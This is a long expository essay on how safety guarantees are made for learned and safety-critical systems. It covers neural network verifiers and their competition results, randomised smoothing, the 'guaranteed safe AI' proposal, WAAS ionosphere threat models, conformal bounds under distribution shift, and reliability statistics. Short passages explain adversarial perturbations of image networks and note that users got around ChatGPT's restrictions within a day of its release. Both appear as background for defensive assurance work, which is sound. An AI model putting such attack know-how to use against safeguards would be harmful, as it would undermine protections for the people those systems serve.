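The exact range is 1.8 to 2.2, because x₂ cancels out and y is 2x₁. The calculated range is twice as wide because it adds the highest value of the first term, which requires x₂ = −0.1, to the highest value of the second, which requires x₂ = 0.1. Such a bound is never too narrow, but it can be too wide to prove a true claim, such as the claim here that y never exceeds 2.3.

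Branching solves this by dividing the inputs into smaller ranges. If x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0, the first term is between 0.9 and 1.2 and the second is between 0.8 and 1.1, so y is between 1.7 and 2.3. The other half of x₂'s range gives the same bounds, which completes the proof. Four parts give a range of 1.75 to 2.25, and twenty give 1.79 to 2.21, so halving the error doubles the work. Dividing the range of x₁ in half instead would not help, because the two results together would still cover 1.6 to 2.4.

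As with the pendulum proofs in the first view, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 boxes. Doing the same for the 3,072 values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels produces so many boxes that their count has 925 digits.

Modern verifiers, the programs that do these calculations, need less branching because they use formulas as bounds instead of fixed numbers. In the tiny network, they add x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ to get 2x₁, which gives the exact range without branching. The bounds are less exact for a relu whose input can be positive or negative. If z lies between −1 and 3, the best straight line above relu(z) is 0.75(z + 1), which gives 0.75 at z = 0, where the true value is 0. Treating negative and positive z as separate cases removes this error, because relu is a straight line on each side of zero. Verifiers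 for image networks therefore usually branch on these relus instead of on pixels. Twenty such relus can produce about a million cases, but the verifier can drop a case as soon as its bounds prove the property.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without any calculation inside the network, so it works for networks of any size. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how far this answer can be relied on. If the network answers "vehicle" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, the most common answer stays the same for any change to the image smaller than:

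R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. The formula holds because changing the image moves the cloud of noisy copies without altering its shape, and a small change can move only a small part of the cloud into the region where the network gives another answer. In the worst case, a change of size r reduces p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = R.

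Nobody knows p exactly, so the system has to estimate it. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the network classifies all 1,000 noisy copies as "vehicle". By the same calculation as for the traffic-sign wrapper, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and R is 0.62. If the network classified all 10,000 out of 10,000 copies as "vehicle", R would rise only to 0.80.

An R of 0.62 allows a single pixel value to change by 62% of its full range. But if all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image change by the same amount, each may change by only 0.16% of its range, less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

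The method takes a lot of computation for a car. At ten images a second and 1,000 copies of each image, the network must run 10,000 times a second. It must also recognise objects through heavy noise, which usually reduces its accuracy. Because the guarantee comes from a sample, it holds only with a stated confidence, like the bounds in the second view.

### What verifiers can prove

An annual competition shows what verifiers can do without sampling. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) had eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs and a property, and the tool must prove the property or find a counterexample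 within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows some of its results.

| Network | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 13,000 parameters | Turn advice obeys written rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier VGG-16, 138 million parameters | Same label after changes to between one and all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
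| Image classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | Same label after small changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | Same label after small changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Simplified object detector | Still finds the same object after small changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign readers, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Same label after small changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

When researchers first checked the aircraft properties, some took days and others never finished. Three tools now settle all 186, each in under two minutes. Much of this improvement depends on branching. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes similar bounds without branching, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

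A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In some VGG-16 problems, only one pixel changes, while the much smaller transformers contain more complicated functions than ReLU. The success rates are also not typical of those for everyday images, because the designers of several benchmarks removed the easy cases.

Whether a network can be formally verified depends as much on the property being checked as on the network. *No Trust without regulation!* (Terrier, 2023) distinguishes between learned systems that have a mathematical specification and those that do not. The aircraft networks have one, because engineers can write down which advice is wrong in which situation. The paper also reports on an industrial system that monitors for broken anchor lines on offshore drilling platforms, where formal analysis established the range of conditions in which the system meets its specification.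 Nobody can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so for image networks verifiers mostly check that small changes to the input do not change the answer, a property called robustness.

Making a network robust enough to verify reduces its accuracy. One set of networks in the competition was trained to make proofs possible, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. When each pixel value could change by up to 2 brightness steps out of 255, the standard network in this set labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label was correct and robust for 66.0%. When the change could be up to 8 steps, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks label well over 95% correctly. At these rates, a car that had to ignore every image without a proof would ignore about a third of its images with the 2-step limit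 and almost two thirds with the 8-step limit.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The winner gave one incorrect answer, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Those proofs may be correct, but ACT was wrong ten times on other problems, and the transformer benchmark is poor at exposing false proofs because its designers removed nearly all images with counterexamples.

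Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. For 50 properties of a cruise controller, the winner reported 34 proofs and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so the winner must have disagreed with each of them on at least one property. The organisers penalised neither side, because their rules allow counterexamples that break a property only within a rounding error of 0.0001.

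### Robustness is not accuracy

Bloomfield and Rushby object that a car needs accurate perception, and a network can be robust without being accurate. For example, a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust. A robustness proof also covers only small changes to images that someone has already labelled, and the next image from the road may be unlike any of them. They add that guaranteed robustness has not scaled to a self-driving car's object detector. The detector in the table is a step in that direction, but it is a cut-down version that works on 52-by-52-pixel images.

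The best reply is to prove accuracy over a different set of images. In another of the competition's benchmarks, a generator network draws what a car's camera would see, given the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the drawn image, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the chosen distance for every combination of the five numbers in a given range. This is a claim about accuracy, like "the radar is never wrong by more than 3 m". With only five inputs, branching is practical even though the largest of these networks has 68 million parameters. The winner settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. Terrier describes a similar idea, in which a simulator serves as the specification.

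This answers the logical part of the objection, since such a proof is about the true distance. The practical part remains, because the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator can't produce an overturned trailer at night, the proof doesn't cover that case. In this benchmark, the network that estimates the distance was also trained alongside the generator, so the two may share errors. Engineers can test the generator by searching for its closest match to each of many real photographs, but this gives only a statistical estimate of how often the proof applies.

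### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending proof from single networks to an AI system's effects on the world. Their argument for this is that testing can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its restrictions within a day of its release. A guaranteed safe system would have three parts:

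- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

The braking example is a small version of this approach. Its world model is the stopping-distance formula, together with the assumption that the brakes slow the car by at least 5.3 m/s². The specification is that the gap never reaches zero, and the verifier is the calculation that shows a 5 m margin is enough.

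The proposal does not depend on how the AI was built. If the verifier can prove each output safe before it is used, nobody needs to understand how the AI works. In that form, the proposal is closer to a guard with a very detailed model of the world than to an assured component.

The main objection is that the world model and the specification are unverified. The delivery robot in the third view repeatedly broke its limit despite a proof, because the model left out effects such as wheel slip. Similarly, the verification competition's stability proofs for a drone's controller use a small neural network that only approximates how the drone moves. Specifications are even harder for a property like "causes no harm". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable stand-in for harm may work in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it. Bloomfield and Rushby call the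 whole proposal speculative.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is provably safe in the model has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ probability of being safe in reality. For 1,000 steps, that lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Long plans therefore need an extremely accurate model, and the value of ε cannot be established by proof.

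They also suggest allowing for everything a person might do instead of predicting what the person will do. This makes the proof more reliable but can make the system useless. The car in the braking example takes 3.8 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, and a pedestrian running at 3 m/s covers 11.5 m in that time. If the proof has to cover every direction a pedestrian might run, the car can't pass anyone within 11.5 m of its path at that speed.

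They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But such an AI might succeed by correcting its mistakes along the way, and its model might be impossible for humans to inspect. Their most convincing reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can criticise and test them. However, approaches differ in how much they assume. A geofence needs a model of one aircraft's motion, whereas a household robot, one of the paper's examples, needs a model of homes and the people in them.

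### What machine-written proofs change

AI systems now write proofs that a computer can check, which greatly weakens the objection that formal proof takes too much expert labour. Terrier recalls that prominent computer scientists predicted in 1979 that program verification was bound to fail, yet certification processes in aviation, railways and nuclear power now recommend formal methods. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to do much of the work, and point out that nobody has to trust the AI or understand its proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it. AI also helps people build verifiers faster. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude to write Vibecheck in two months, and the tool came second in the 2026 competition, with no incorrect answers in the main track.

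The benefit is greatest where the specification is simple or already exists. For example, when an AI translates a program from one language to another, the old program defines what the new one must do. Most neural network verifiers do not yet offer the same protection, because users have to trust the verifier's code. Ladner and colleagues have a long-term goal of requiring tools to produce proofs that others can check.

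Better provers only partly offset the computation that branching requires. One of the competition's benchmarks encodes logic puzzles as small networks, so verifying a network can be as hard as solving the hardest of these puzzles. A prover also cannot prove a bound that is false, so for the 12 counterexamples in the camera benchmark, someone has to improve the networks or accept a wider bound.

The objection about the world model and the specification still mostly applies. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates differ. This would help reviewers find mistakes, but a proof checker only confirms that a proof establishes its stated claim, not that the claim is the one people need. Suppose an AI writes the specification "the car never hits a pedestrian it has detected". A car that detects no pedestrians would satisfy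 this even if it hit some, and the checker would accept the proof.

Engineers also have to check by measurement whether a world model is true. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. In some memory chips, for instance, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the data in the next row. A proof about the software rules out such an attack only if its world model describes the chip correctly, which engineers have to establish by testing chips.

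## Can the range of uncertainty be known in advance?

Each of the four views depends on a statement of what can happen, such as an uncertainty set, a threat model or a range of inputs. A proof, bound or guard may fail without warning outside those conditions.

Optimists hold that engineers can use physics, data and expert review to determine the range of conditions. For example, a motor cannot deliver more torque than its current allows, and years of records show how satellite clocks fail. Sceptics reply that the damaging case is usually one that nobody listed. Designers protect a system against the dangers they list, so the remaining failures tend to come from dangers they did not list.

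### What the WAAS panel found missing

In late 1999, concerns arose about the design of WAAS and its developers' plan to prove it safe. The FAA responded by forming the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel, which first met in early 2000. Its members came from government, Stanford University and companies such as Raytheon. Over two years, the panel changed several components that could not be shown to meet the required integrity.

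*Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* (2012), by panel members Walter, Enge and DeCleene, ranks the need for threat models first among its lessons and says that these were originally what WAAS lacked most. A threat model lists dangerous conditions, with the size and likelihood of each. Without one, engineers can report that a system has worked so far but cannot calculate how well it protects its users.

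Intuition is a poor substitute for this calculation. A pilot flies at most tens of thousands of approaches, so personal experience reveals little about risks below 1 in 10,000. Even a fault that occurs only once a century has about a 1 in 880,000 chance of occurring in any given hour. The combined risk from all faults must stay below 1 in 10 million per approach.

Good operating data can also hide a fault. In one of the panel members' examples, a receiver uses eight satellites, and an error of 25 m in one satellite's signal shifts the calculated height by only 4 m, well within the protection level of 33 m. If the receiver then loses a different satellite low in the sky, the same error shifts the height by 50 m, which exceeds the new protection level of 49 m. Checking each satellite's signal would easily reveal the error, which a check of the calculated height would miss. The panel therefore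 required WAAS to protect every usable combination of satellites.

Walter and colleagues exclude threats that are physically impossible or extremely unlikely. They model the remaining threats using physical knowledge, simulation and data collected in the worst conditions, and a body of experts has to accept the models. Physicists do not fully understand the ionosphere, so its threat model relies mostly on data and is especially conservative.

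### Why mixed data have heavy tails

Satellite navigation errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian partly because conditions change, so a data set mixes errors from several distributions. Walter and colleagues illustrate this by simulating 2,900 errors with a standard deviation of 1 and 100 with a standard deviation of 2.

An engineer who fits a single Gaussian to all 3,000 errors gets a standard deviation of 1.05. A bound of 5.33 standard deviations is then 5.6, and it should fail once in 10 million cases but actually fails about once in 5,800, because 5.6 is only 2.8 standard deviations for the wider distribution. A sample of 3,000 contains an average of 0.5 errors that large, so the engineer would often see no sign of the problem in the data.

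Engineers can fix this by separating the distributions. For example, reflections distort signals more when the satellite is near the horizon, so engineers can group the errors by the satellite's height above the horizon and calculate a bound for each group. They need physical knowledge to choose the groups because, as with uncertainty wrappers, missing a condition that matters makes the bound too narrow.

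### How storms changed the threat model

The WAAS threat model for the ionosphere is essentially a table of the worst errors found in recorded storms. The original version used storms from 2000 and 2001. In October 2003, less than four months after WAAS entered service for safety-critical use, a stronger storm left a compact patch of dense charge over northern Florida that lasted into the night. WAAS detected the patch, but if it had been slightly further southwest, the system might have missed it for some time, and the allowance in the threat model would have been too small.

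Any bound set at the worst case on record has this weakness. If the order in which storms occur is unrelated to their severity, then by the same reasoning as in conformal prediction, the next storm has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being worse than all n storms on record. After nine storms, that chance is 10%.

*WAAS and the Ionosphere* (Sparks, Altshuler and colleagues, 2026) traces six revisions of the threat model. The first, in 2007, came with the detector for extreme storms, which, when triggered, withdraws vertical guidance for at least eight hours. Engineers no longer had to predict how severe the worst storm could be, as long as the detector would catch it.

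The same revision made the recorded storms harder to detect. Engineers recalculated each storm as if WAAS had lost up to half of its stations, starting from one side of the network. In other runs, they removed the one or two measurements that most clearly revealed a disturbance, a method they called "malicious deprivation". The table therefore covers storms in places where WAAS can barely detect them.

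Even so, later data exposed gaps. The storms of 2011 to 2015 were much weaker than those of 2003, but data from them still raised some values in the table, partly because new stations observed the ionosphere from new places. In June 2013, a deep, narrow trough formed in the charge off the coast of Mexico. Only one measurement detected it, and WAAS's rules excluded that measurement because it came from too far south. According to Sparks and colleagues, none of the system's protections adequately covered this event. In May 2023, engineers raised the minimum bound in the southernmost band from 3 m to 6 m.

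Both sides can cite this history. The FAA has recorded no hazardous event, and engineers found the 2013 gap by analysing stored data, not by investigating an accident. But aircraft relied on an incomplete list of threats for years.

### Statistical bounds after conditions change

Bounds on learned models' predictions have been less reliable when conditions change. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods whose bounds should each contain the true value 95% of the time. It used seven engineering datasets, each split so that the test conditions differed from the training conditions. For example, some models learned from concrete up to 28 days old and then predicted the strength of older concrete. Others learned from a cheap air-quality sensor's readings before December and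 then interpreted its winter readings.

When conditions stayed the same, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. After the severe changes, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give a bound, and none was consistently better than the others. Careful tuning did not help, because improvements on the old data did not predict improvements on the new data.

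Some methods fail because their bounds do not widen in unfamiliar conditions. A decision tree has no branches beyond its training data, so it gives 90-day-old concrete the same bound as the oldest concrete it was trained on. *SteelAgent* (2026) reports a similar problem in a system that predicts the properties of steel. The system's 90% bounds on strength covered between 37.6% and 91.0% of cases, depending on which data the researchers held out. The average width of the bounds varied only from 357 to 412 megapascals, so a user could hardly have told from the width that the bounds had failed.

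The twelfth method in the benchmark, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. If rain accounts for 10% of the calibration images but 50% of the new ones, each rainy calibration image counts five times. This restores the guarantee if the new inputs fall within the range of the calibration inputs and the same input still implies the same distribution of outcomes.

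When the first assumption failed, the method usually gave an infinite bound, which amounts to refusing to answer. After a severe change, it did so in 85% of cases. Lawal and colleagues consider this a legitimate safety response, but coverage was only 67% on the few concrete samples for which the method gave a finite bound. A failure of the second assumption is harder to notice. In winter, the ageing air-quality sensor produced familiar readings that no longer corresponded to the same concentrations of carbon monoxide, and no reweighting of the inputs can correct this.

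Other methods replace these assumptions with different ones. Those in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) kept their coverage when the proportions of 26 known groups changed in an unknown way, but they do not cover new groups. The version designed for the worst case gave far more coverage than requested, so its bounds were too cautious. *C-GRPO* (2026) includes a theorem that coverage falls by no more than the distance between the old and new distributions. If that distance is at most 0.05, for example, 90% coverage stays at or above 85%. But establishing the distance requires data from the new conditions.

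### Bounds that adapt during operation

A system can also adjust its bounds as it learns how often they fail. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a simple rule for this in 2021. Let α be the permitted failure rate and αₜ the rate the system aims for at step t. After each case, it updates its aim:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the bound and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the aim by 0.009, which widens the next bound. Each success raises the aim by 0.001, so nine successes cancel one miss. Over 10,000 cases, the failure rate ends up within one percentage point of 10%, however the conditions change.

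This guarantee holds even if the future does not resemble the past, but it requires the true value after each prediction. WAAS has these values because the exact positions of its reference stations are known, but a car may never obtain the true distance to a vehicle it has passed.

The guarantee also holds only on average over time. If snow suddenly makes every bound too narrow, the rule allows up to 12 misses in a row before the aim drops below zero and the bound becomes infinite. That may be acceptable for a delivery forecast, but not for an emergency brake.

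*SteelAgent* suggests using the same information more modestly, to raise an alarm when recent coverage falls too low. Suppose the alarm sounds after five misses in ten cases. If the cases are independent and coverage is really 90%, a given set of ten has about a 1 in 600 chance of triggering a false alarm. If coverage has fallen to 37.6%, the first ten cases at that level have an 87% chance of triggering the alarm. By the time it sounds, the dependent system has already relied on several false bounds.

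### The Rohrs counterexamples

A proof can fail in the same way a statistical bound can. Adaptive controllers adjust their own gains as they run until the controlled system behaves like a chosen model. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several such controllers would remain stable even if the system's parameters were unknown.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues pointed out in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983) that all these proofs relied on the unrealistic assumption that the designer knew the system's relative degree, which determines how quickly its response falls off at high frequencies. Real systems always have some fast dynamics that the model omits, such as the bending of a shaft.

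In their main example, the designer's model is 2/(s + 1), while the real system is:

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The second factor hardly affects slow signals. With feedback of strength K, the designer's model is stable for every positive K. The real system has the characteristic equation s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K = 0, so by the Routh criterion it is stable only when K is below 17.0. The controller started at K = 0.65, which gave it a gain margin of 26, far more than the factor of 2 that flight control typically requires.

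Adaptation used up this margin. In one simulation, the command was zero and a constant disturbance shifted the measured output. The controller increased K as long as any error remained, but no finite K could remove the error completely, so K grew until the system became unstable. Small oscillating disturbances had the same effect. Halving the part of the disturbance that remains in the output quadruples the time to instability but does not prevent it.

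Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. When a journal published the 1985 version of their paper, the editor added a commentary and noted that the paper had already "spurred much discussion" among specialists.

The proofs were mathematically correct, but their uncertainty set covered any value of the parameters and no additional dynamics. Designers could enlarge the set once they knew what was missing. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proved that limiting the adjustable gains keeps the signals bounded for a class of fast dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. In that example, the limit on K would have to be below 17, and a designer needs to know something about the fast dynamics to choose it. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*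 (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) gave a similar result for linear systems whose internal states engineers can measure.

### Attackers

Under aviation's standard of specific risk, engineers may average only over random events. This excludes attacks, because attackers choose when and where they happen. If one input in a billion makes a system fail, an attacker who can find that input can use it every time.

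Changes to an image can affect a network's score far more when an attacker chooses them than when they are random. Suppose a colour image has 150,528 pixel values, each of which affects the score equally and changes up or down by the same small amount. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is √150,528, or about 388, times the effect of one change. An attacker who knows the network's weights can choose every direction so that the effects add up, making the total 150,528 times the effect of one change, or about 388 times the typical random total.

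Suppose the network gives a wrong answer only if the total is six times its typical random size. Random changes make the total that large in about one in a billion images. The attacker can do so in every image, with changes 65 times smaller. Real networks are more complicated, but in 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy showed that the method works on them. They changed the pixel values of a panda photograph by about one brightness step, and a leading network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

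Adaptive bounds protect only partially against attackers. The rule of Gibbs and Candès keeps the average failure rate at the permitted 10% even under attack, but the attacker can choose which cases fail. A proof for every input in a set, such as all changes of up to two brightness steps, holds whichever of those inputs the attacker chooses. But it doesn't cover inputs outside the set, and a sticker on a traffic sign changes a few pixels by far more than two steps. Threat models therefore have to describe the attacker's capabilities, since past frequencies are of little use for predicting an attacker's choices.

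### Safety factors and what nobody has modelled

Doorn and Hansson ask whether probabilistic design should replace safety factors. The answer depends partly on how much the models leave out. The argument for replacing safety factors is that designs with the same factor can have very different risks of failure. Suppose beams must each carry a load of 100 units and their average strength is 150, which gives a safety factor of 1.5. If their strength follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 15% of the average, about 1 beam in 76 fails. If the standard deviation is 5%, fewer than 1 in 10 billion fail, and the designer could use less material.

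The objection is that the calculated probability covers only the causes of failure included in the model. Suppose a designer reduces the more uniform beam's average strength to 131, which gives a calculated failure probability of 1 in a million, and corrosion that nobody had considered then removes 20% of the strength.

| Design | Calculated failure probability | Failure probability after corrosion |
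|---|---|---|
| Average strength 131, set by probability | 1 in 1 million | 17% |
| Average strength 150, set by safety factor | Less than 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 2,300 |

The safety factor thus gives considerable protection against a danger that neither design's calculation includes. This supports Doorn and Hansson's conclusion that the two methods complement each other. But a 40% loss of strength would make most beams of either design fail. A margin also protects only if the unknown cause acts on the quantity that has the margin and stops before using it up. Rohrs's controller, for example, had a gain margin of 26, but its gain kept growing.

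WAAS engineers first used a small factor of this kind. They multiplied the errors in the original threat model by 1.1, a value that Sparks and colleagues call arbitrary, and dropped the factor in 2007 when they introduced more demanding simulations. It would probably not have covered the trough of 2013, since the repair doubled the minimum bound in the southernmost band. In this case, looking for specific threats achieved more than a small general factor, though a factor of 2 might have covered the trough while making the service available less often.

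### Monitoring a proof's own assumptions

If engineers cannot be sure that a proof's assumptions will always hold, the system can check them during operation. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, propose a method with three steps:

1. Engineers prove the system safe under explicit assumptions.
2. They build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it currently holds.
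3. The system combines these estimates into one probability that the proof applies, and hands over to a fallback or a person if this is too low.

In the braking example, the proof assumes that the brakes can slow the car by at least 5.3 m/s² and that the radar is wrong by at most 3 m. If the monitors give probabilities of 99% and 95% that these assumptions hold, and the assumptions are independent, the proof applies with a probability of 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. Heavy rain could affect both the brakes and the radar, so this product may be wrong. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore also offer methods that learn such connections from data and use them to combine the estimates. In tests on a simple car problem and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors predicted safety violations better than the individual monitors did.

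An alarm is useful only if broken assumptions usually lead to danger. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that if at most 5% of the real runs that the model cannot reproduce are safe, and at most 10% of the modelled runs that break the assumptions are safe, then at most 15% of all runs that break the assumptions are safe. Such low percentages are hard to achieve when the safety proof is cautious, and the more margin a design has, the larger the share of its alarms that are false. For example, a car whose brakes manage only 5.2 m/s² breaks the assumption but will nearly always stop in time, because the radar is rarely wrong by the full 3 m.

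The storm detectors in WAAS are monitors of this kind, and they can miss a false assumption. In June 2013, the assumed model of the ionosphere was false near Acapulco, but WAAS had excluded the only measurement that could have revealed this. A monitor also can't check an assumption that nobody has written down, such as the absence of fast dynamics assumed in the design of the early adaptive controllers.

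### What evidence would settle the question

The most direct way to test a range for a particular system is to set it using data from some conditions and check it against data from others. Random samples from the same data are not enough, because they contain the same storms, seasons and machines. Lawal and colleagues recommend splitting calibration data by deployment unit, for example by whole engines instead of individual readings. Engineers can also hold back an entire winter or the most recent storms. The original WAAS threat model would have failed this test on the October 2003 storm.

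A single case outside the range shows that it was too narrow, but cases inside it are weaker evidence that it is wide enough. If 30 new and independent storms all stay within the range, engineers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 storm in 10 will exceed it. To show that the risk is very low, they therefore need either a physical reason why larger errors cannot occur or a detector that withdraws the service when they might. Engineers should test the detector on conditions that its designers have not seen, and record whether it acts before an error exceeds the range.

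If someone might attack the system, a long record without failures is weak evidence. A proof that covers everything the attacker can do would settle the question, and a determined but unsuccessful search for failures by skilled attackers would at least be relevant evidence.

WAAS has much of this evidence, because its engineers have 25 years of storm data, understand some of the physics and can withdraw the service. The developers of a neural network that interprets street scenes have no comparable list of conditions, so they cannot hold some back for testing. They can show that the network still works under the changes they have thought of, but they have to assume its range of uncertainty.

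## Can very low failure rates be shown?

Even when engineers know every condition a system will meet, they have to show that it fails rarely enough. For airliners, regulators in the United States and Europe want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operating life of an aircraft type. Engineers express this as a probability of at most 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. A system 10,000 times worse would fail about once in 11 years of continuous running, so it would probably pass any practical test without failing.

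### How much a run without failures proves

The calculation behind the traffic-sign wrapper's bounds also gives a general rule. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 successes, for example, the failure probability could still be 0.3%. This is the best case, because it assumes that the trials resemble future use and that someone would have noticed every failure. One failure among the 1,000 trials raises the figure to 0.47%, and two raise it to 0.63%.

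To support the claim that it meets the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a system would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running at once. Even a system that exactly meets the target would have only a 5% chance of passing this test.

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined possible ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

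Testing faster than real time also works for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes 0.1 seconds, the expected testing time is 1.3 years. But a flight control computer receives at least ten inputs a second, so tests of that length would run no faster than real time. Having several teams write versions that vote on each output doesn't help either, because showing that the versions rarely fail together takes just as much testing.

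Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking how much a test should change someone's beliefs. If every failure probability from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first, the chance of m more successes after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After n hours without a failure, the chance of another n is about 50%, and the chance of another 10n is only about 9%. Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineering mailing list, quotes a summary of the 1993 paper in which Strigini says that the flying done before certification added almost nothing to whatever confidence people had claimed beforehand, and that the other evidence did not make such claims plausible.

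### What prior confidence adds

Airliners nevertheless have a very good safety record, and their regulators ask for evidence of careful work rather than statistical proof that the software is reliable. The standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical of four levels of software and 26 for the least critical. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests that this may be enough because meeting more objectives makes it more likely that the software has no dangerous faults, and software without faults never fails, however long it runs.

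Someone who is 95% sure that a system has no faults can therefore be at least 95% sure that it will never fail. But that leaves a 5% chance of a faulty system, which might fail on its first day. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, showed how to combine this prior confidence with a test. Let P be the prior probability that the system has no faults, and q its failure probability per hour if it does. After n hours without a failure, the probability of another m hours without one is:

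[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

The denominator is the probability of passing the test, and the numerator is the probability of passing it and then surviving the further period. Nobody knows q, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest answer, which is why it is called conservative Bayesian inference. The table shows the result for P = 95%, a test of 10,000 hours and a further period ten times as long.

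| Failure rate if the system has faults | Chance that a faulty system passes the test | Chance of no faults after the test | Chance of another 100,000 hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 0.005% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 37% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| 1 in 41,000 hours | 78% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 90% | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 99% | 95.0% | 99.5% |

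If the failure rate is high, a faulty system almost never passes, so passing is strong evidence that there are no faults. If the rate is low, even a faulty system will probably survive the further period. The worst case is a rate in between, about 0.24/n, where the chance of another 10n hours without failure is 0.964. This minimum chance is the same for any large n.

Assuming a very high failure rate is therefore not cautious, because it makes the test seem more informative than it is. Strigini and Povyakalo also proved that spreading the doubt over several failure rates is never worse than placing it all on the rate that gives the worst result, so the engineer has to justify only P.

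Most of the 96.4% comes from P. The test reduces the risk of a failure from at most 5% to 3.6% over the next 10n hours, or to 1.3% over the next n. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculated how much prior confidence an engineer needs in order to be 95% sure of avoiding failure. A prior of 82% is enough if the future period is as long as the past one. A period ten times as long requires 93%, and one 100 times as long requires almost 95%, so the test then adds practically nothing.

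### Bootstrapping

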